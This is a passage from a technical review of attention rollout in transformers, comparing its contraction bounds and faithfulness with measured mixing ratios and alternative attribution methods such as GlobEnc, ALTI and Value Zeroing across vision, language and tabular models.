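| DeiT-B | Image, trained with labels | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Image, trained with labels | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Language | 99.7% | 89.7% |
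| DistilBERT | Language | 100% | 96.8% |
| FT-Transformer, three versions | Tables | 11–44% | 10–32% |

(Rola tested FT-Transformer on 4,000 table rows for each of three training runs.)

The special tokens cause nearly all failures in DINOv2 and the two language models. A special token can receive more attention from another token than it gives itself, like token 1 in the example above. In DINOv2, the special tokens also include four registers, learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. At about half of DINOv2's layers, a single register or CLS token belongs to every pair of rows furthest apart in the averaged attention. Ignoring that token lowers κ by up to 0.16, so a token outside the image can determine how much the attention seems to mix the image patches.

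The bound fails in the later layers of DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, even among patches, and Rola found no explanation for this. Most of these failures are small. At the median failure, the bound overstates the part of the coefficient due to attention by 1.6% in DeiT-B and 3.7% in ViT-B/16. For FT-Transformer on housing data, which has only nine tokens, the figure is 23–38%.

### Why the bound for the whole rollout is still too high

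Nearly every factor is exact in DINOv2, but the bound for the whole rollout is far too high. The table compares the average bound for single images with the coefficient of the rollout averaged over all 512 images. The last column gives the factor per layer that would produce this coefficient.

| Model | Layers | Average bound | κ of the averaged rollout | Equivalent factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
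| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.44 | 0.093 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.36 | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.065 | 0.0022 | 0.77 |

One reason for the gap is that the coefficient of a product is usually smaller than the product of the coefficients. The other is that averaging attention matrices over images can lower the coefficient. Suppose that in one image each of two tokens attends only to itself, and in a second image each attends only to the other. Both attention matrices have κ = 1, the largest possible value, but every entry of their average is ½, so its κ is 0.

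The effect is considerable in DINOv2-B, where the median κ of a single image's attention matrix ranges from 0.43 to 0.94 across layers. For attention averaged over images, the range is 0.19 to 0.78.

Rola doesn't report κ for the rollouts of single images, but the table limits its average, which can't be below the κ of the averaged rollout or above the average bound. For DINOv2-L, the average must lie between 0.0022 and 0.065, so the rollout of a typical single image has largely collapsed too. For DINOv2-S, the range is much wider, from 0.093 to 0.44.

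The cruder Doeblin bound, 1 − nε, uses only the smallest attention weight ε. Rola computed it for attention averaged over images, which favours the bound because averaging raises weights close to zero. The bound still exceeded the attention matrix's κ at every layer, by factors of 1.06 to 4.5. The average excess per layer was 24–41%, depending on the model. An excess of 24% in each of 12 layers would compound to a factor of about 13. Proofs that rely on such an ε, including the one for graph attention, remain valid, but they give little information about how fast a real model collapses.

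DINOv2's rollouts collapse much more slowly than those of the tabular models. After 24 layers, κ for DINOv2-L is about 0.002, roughly 37,000 times what it would be if it halved at every layer. Its patches therefore attend in distinctly different ways, although 24 layers still remove most of the resulting differences from the rollout.

### A collapsed rollout in a working network

DINOv2-L's patch vectors work for tasks such as segmentation, which need a separate answer at each pixel, so the patches must remain distinguishable. If rollout described the model correctly, the spread of each coordinate across the patches would instead shrink, on average over images, to at most 6.5% of its initial value, and perhaps far less.

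Rola concludes that the differences must survive through parts of the network that rollout omits. Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, the MLPs and the normalisation, all of which can preserve or amplify differences between tokens. DINOv2 also multiplies each coordinate of the attention and MLP outputs by a learned number before adding them to the skip path, so the two branches need not have the equal weights used in rollout.

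The measurements don't show how much each part contributes or how large the remaining differences are. But a small κ(R_L) is clearly not enough to conclude that a network's tokens have become interchangeable.

### How much attention changes a token

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists rollout, with its fixed weight of ½, as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. That weight would be right if the skip path and attention contributed vectors of similar length. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do in 32 variants of BERT and RoBERTa.

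They split the output of an attention step into one vector for each input token. This is possible without approximation because attention adds up its inputs, and layer normalisation divides the whole sum by a single number. For token i, let c_i be the part that comes from other tokens and o_i the part that comes from token i itself, through the skip connection or through attention to itself. The mixing ratio is

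r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖c_i‖ + ‖o_i‖)

The table shows the average ratio for Wikipedia text, measured in four ways. The first two use only attention weights, and the last two use the lengths of the vectors.

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no skip connection | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights with rollout's ½ | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths with the skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
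| Vector lengths with skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

BERT's tokens give 97.1% of their attention to other tokens, so a ratio of 18.8% corresponds to an attention weight α of about 0.19. Rollout therefore assumes more than twice as much mixing as the vector lengths indicate.

Kobayashi and colleagues found several reasons for the low ratio. The value and output matrices of BERT-base shrink a typical vector to 88% of its length, which alone would lower the ratio only slightly, to about 47%. Attention also gives large weights to tokens whose transformed vectors are short, as in an attention sink, and the learned scaling in the normalisation reduces attention's share further. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector.

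A single value of α is only a rough summary, because the ratio for individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% and tended to be lower in later layers. For masked words, which the model has to guess from their context, the ratio was 19–30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15–20% overall.

The ratio also fell with model size, from 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 15% in the 24-layer BERT-large. With these ratios as rough values of α, the average path takes about 0.7 attention steps in BERT-tiny, 2.3 in BERT-base and 3.6 in BERT-large, compared with 1, 6 and 12 under rollout's weight of ½. Total mixing still increases with depth, but far more slowly than rollout assumes.

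The choice of α has a large effect on κ. If every layer has the same attention matrix A, multiplying the layerwise bounds gives

κ(R_L) ≤ (1 − α(1 − κ(A)))^L

For most matrices the actual value is below the bound. The 3 × 3 example (κ(A) = 0.5) reaches the bound at every depth, as does a matrix in which all tokens attend identically (κ(A) = 0). The table gives the values for these two cases.

| κ(A) | α | κ(R_L), 12 layers | κ(R_L), 24 layers |
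|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

(For κ(A) = 0, the values are the weight of the path without attention steps.)

In the 3 × 3 example with 12 layers, rollout leaves 3% of the largest difference between rows, but using the measured weight leaves 30%. Correcting α alone may therefore be enough to keep substantial differences in a rollout that seems to have collapsed. Nobody has measured α in the tabular models of Biccari and colleagues. If it were 0.19 there too, identical attention rows would give κ ≈ 0.015 after 20 layers, about 10,000 times the reported value.

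### Corrected scores

Later methods replace the attention matrix in each layer with better estimates of how much the tokens contribute, but still multiply these matrices across layers. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended the vector-length method of Kobayashi and colleagues to include the second layer normalisation, which follows the MLP. They compared several versions on BERT models trained for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the average rank correlation between each version's scores for CLS and gradient-based scores.

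| Matrix used in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, α = ½ (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, α = ½ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual skip connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

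Replacing rollout's fixed ½ with a ratio measured for each token helps on all three tasks, but replacing the attention weights with vector lengths helps more on two of them. So the fixed ½ is only part of rollout's problem, and leaving out the value vectors matters at least as much.

Including the first normalisation without the second ruins the agreement. The mixing ratio of 18.8% also includes only the first normalisation, so its exact value may be unreliable. But without normalisation the ratio is 22.3%, still far below what rollout assumes.

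Gradient scores only estimate importance, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a method is right. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead deleted words and observed how the model's prediction changed. They also proposed another score, ALTI, because a long vector doesn't necessarily contribute much to the sum.

Suppose two tokens contribute (2, 1) and (0, −1) to an output of (2, 0). If credit is proportional to Euclidean length, the second token receives 31%, although it only cancels part of the first token's vector. ALTI starts with the L1 length of the output, subtracts the L1 distance between the token's vector and the output, and replaces negative results with zero. The first token scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the second scores 0 because 2 − 3 is negative. ALTI then divides each score by the total, so the first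 token receives all the credit.

The table shows how much the probability of BERT's predicted class fell when Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words that each method ranked highest. They averaged the fall over several amounts of deletion, up to half the text. A larger fall means the method found words the prediction depended on. Integrated gradients, a standard comparison, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one.

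| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Rollout comes last on all four datasets. Although GlobEnc correlates highly with gradients, it does only somewhat better than rollout and much worse than ALTI. Deletion tests also have a weakness, because a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

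Repeated averaging remains a problem even with better scores. The ALTI scores for each output token are non-negative and sum to one, so each layer's matrix is row-stochastic and the product can collapse as rollout does. How fast it collapses depends on how similar the rows are.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' outputs change. This covers the whole layer, including how the MLP transforms each token's contribution, which GlobEnc and ALTI don't measure. Value Zeroing performed better than earlier scores in the paper's tests.

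*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout's maps for the image model ViT-B/16 hardly changed when the input changed slightly, but were nearly flat and did not pick out any region. A map that is almost the same for every image will be stable whether or not it is informative. Rollout's faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input, was −0.023. The other methods also scored close to zero, so this is only weak evidence against rollout in particular.

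By contrast, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports one test in which rollout did well. When image patches were deleted in order of their rollout scores, a small vision transformer scored 0.221, where a lower score means that the model's confidence fell faster. Random deletion gave 0.480, and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, gave 0.492. On MVTec, another set of industrial images, rollout did better than the last layer's attention weights, but a method that covers random parts of the image did better than both. Even a rollout with nearly identical rows can do well in such tests if those rows give the most weight to the right patches.

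*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) introduced a test for ALTI-Logit, ALTI's successor, that doesn't rely on deletion. The test uses sentences annotated to mark the words that determine whether a verb is singular or plural, so researchers can check the scores directly against the grammar. The paper compares ALTI-Logit with AttnLRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network.

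### Checks for rollout scores

It helps to compute κ(R_L) separately for each input before interpreting rollout scores, because averaging can hide differences between rows. If κ is small, the scores can't show that two outputs relied on different inputs, and only the common row v is left to interpret. In models with special tokens, repeating the computation without them can show whether one of them determines the result.

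An untrained model with the same architecture provides a baseline. If its κ is just as small, the collapse comes from the averaging, not from training. If its common row is also similar, the ranking of the inputs may depend little on training too. In the tabular models, the common row differed from the untrained one, but κ was close to what uniform attention alone would give.

The choice of α affects both how fast the rollout collapses and which layers determine the common row, so it is also worth repeating the computation with several values, such as 0.2 and 0.5, or with measured mixing ratios. If all tokens in a layer attend identically, the first three layers supply 88% of the weight with α = 0.5 but only 47% with α = 0.19. If a ranking changes substantially between the two values, it depends on an assumption about the skip connections, and a method that measures contributions, such as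 ALTI, is a better choice.

Causal language models need a separate baseline because, under a causal mask, a small κ(R_L) only means that every token gives most of its weight to the start of the text. Rola left such models out for this reason. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) does apply rollout to them, comparing it with other methods on GPT-2 and Llama-2.

A rollout with uniform causal attention and the same length, depth and α shows how much of the profile the mask alone produces. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, 12 layers and α = ½, the token at position 100 receives about 23 times as much of the last token's weight as the middle token does. Dividing the model's scores by this baseline better indicates which tokens its attention favours.
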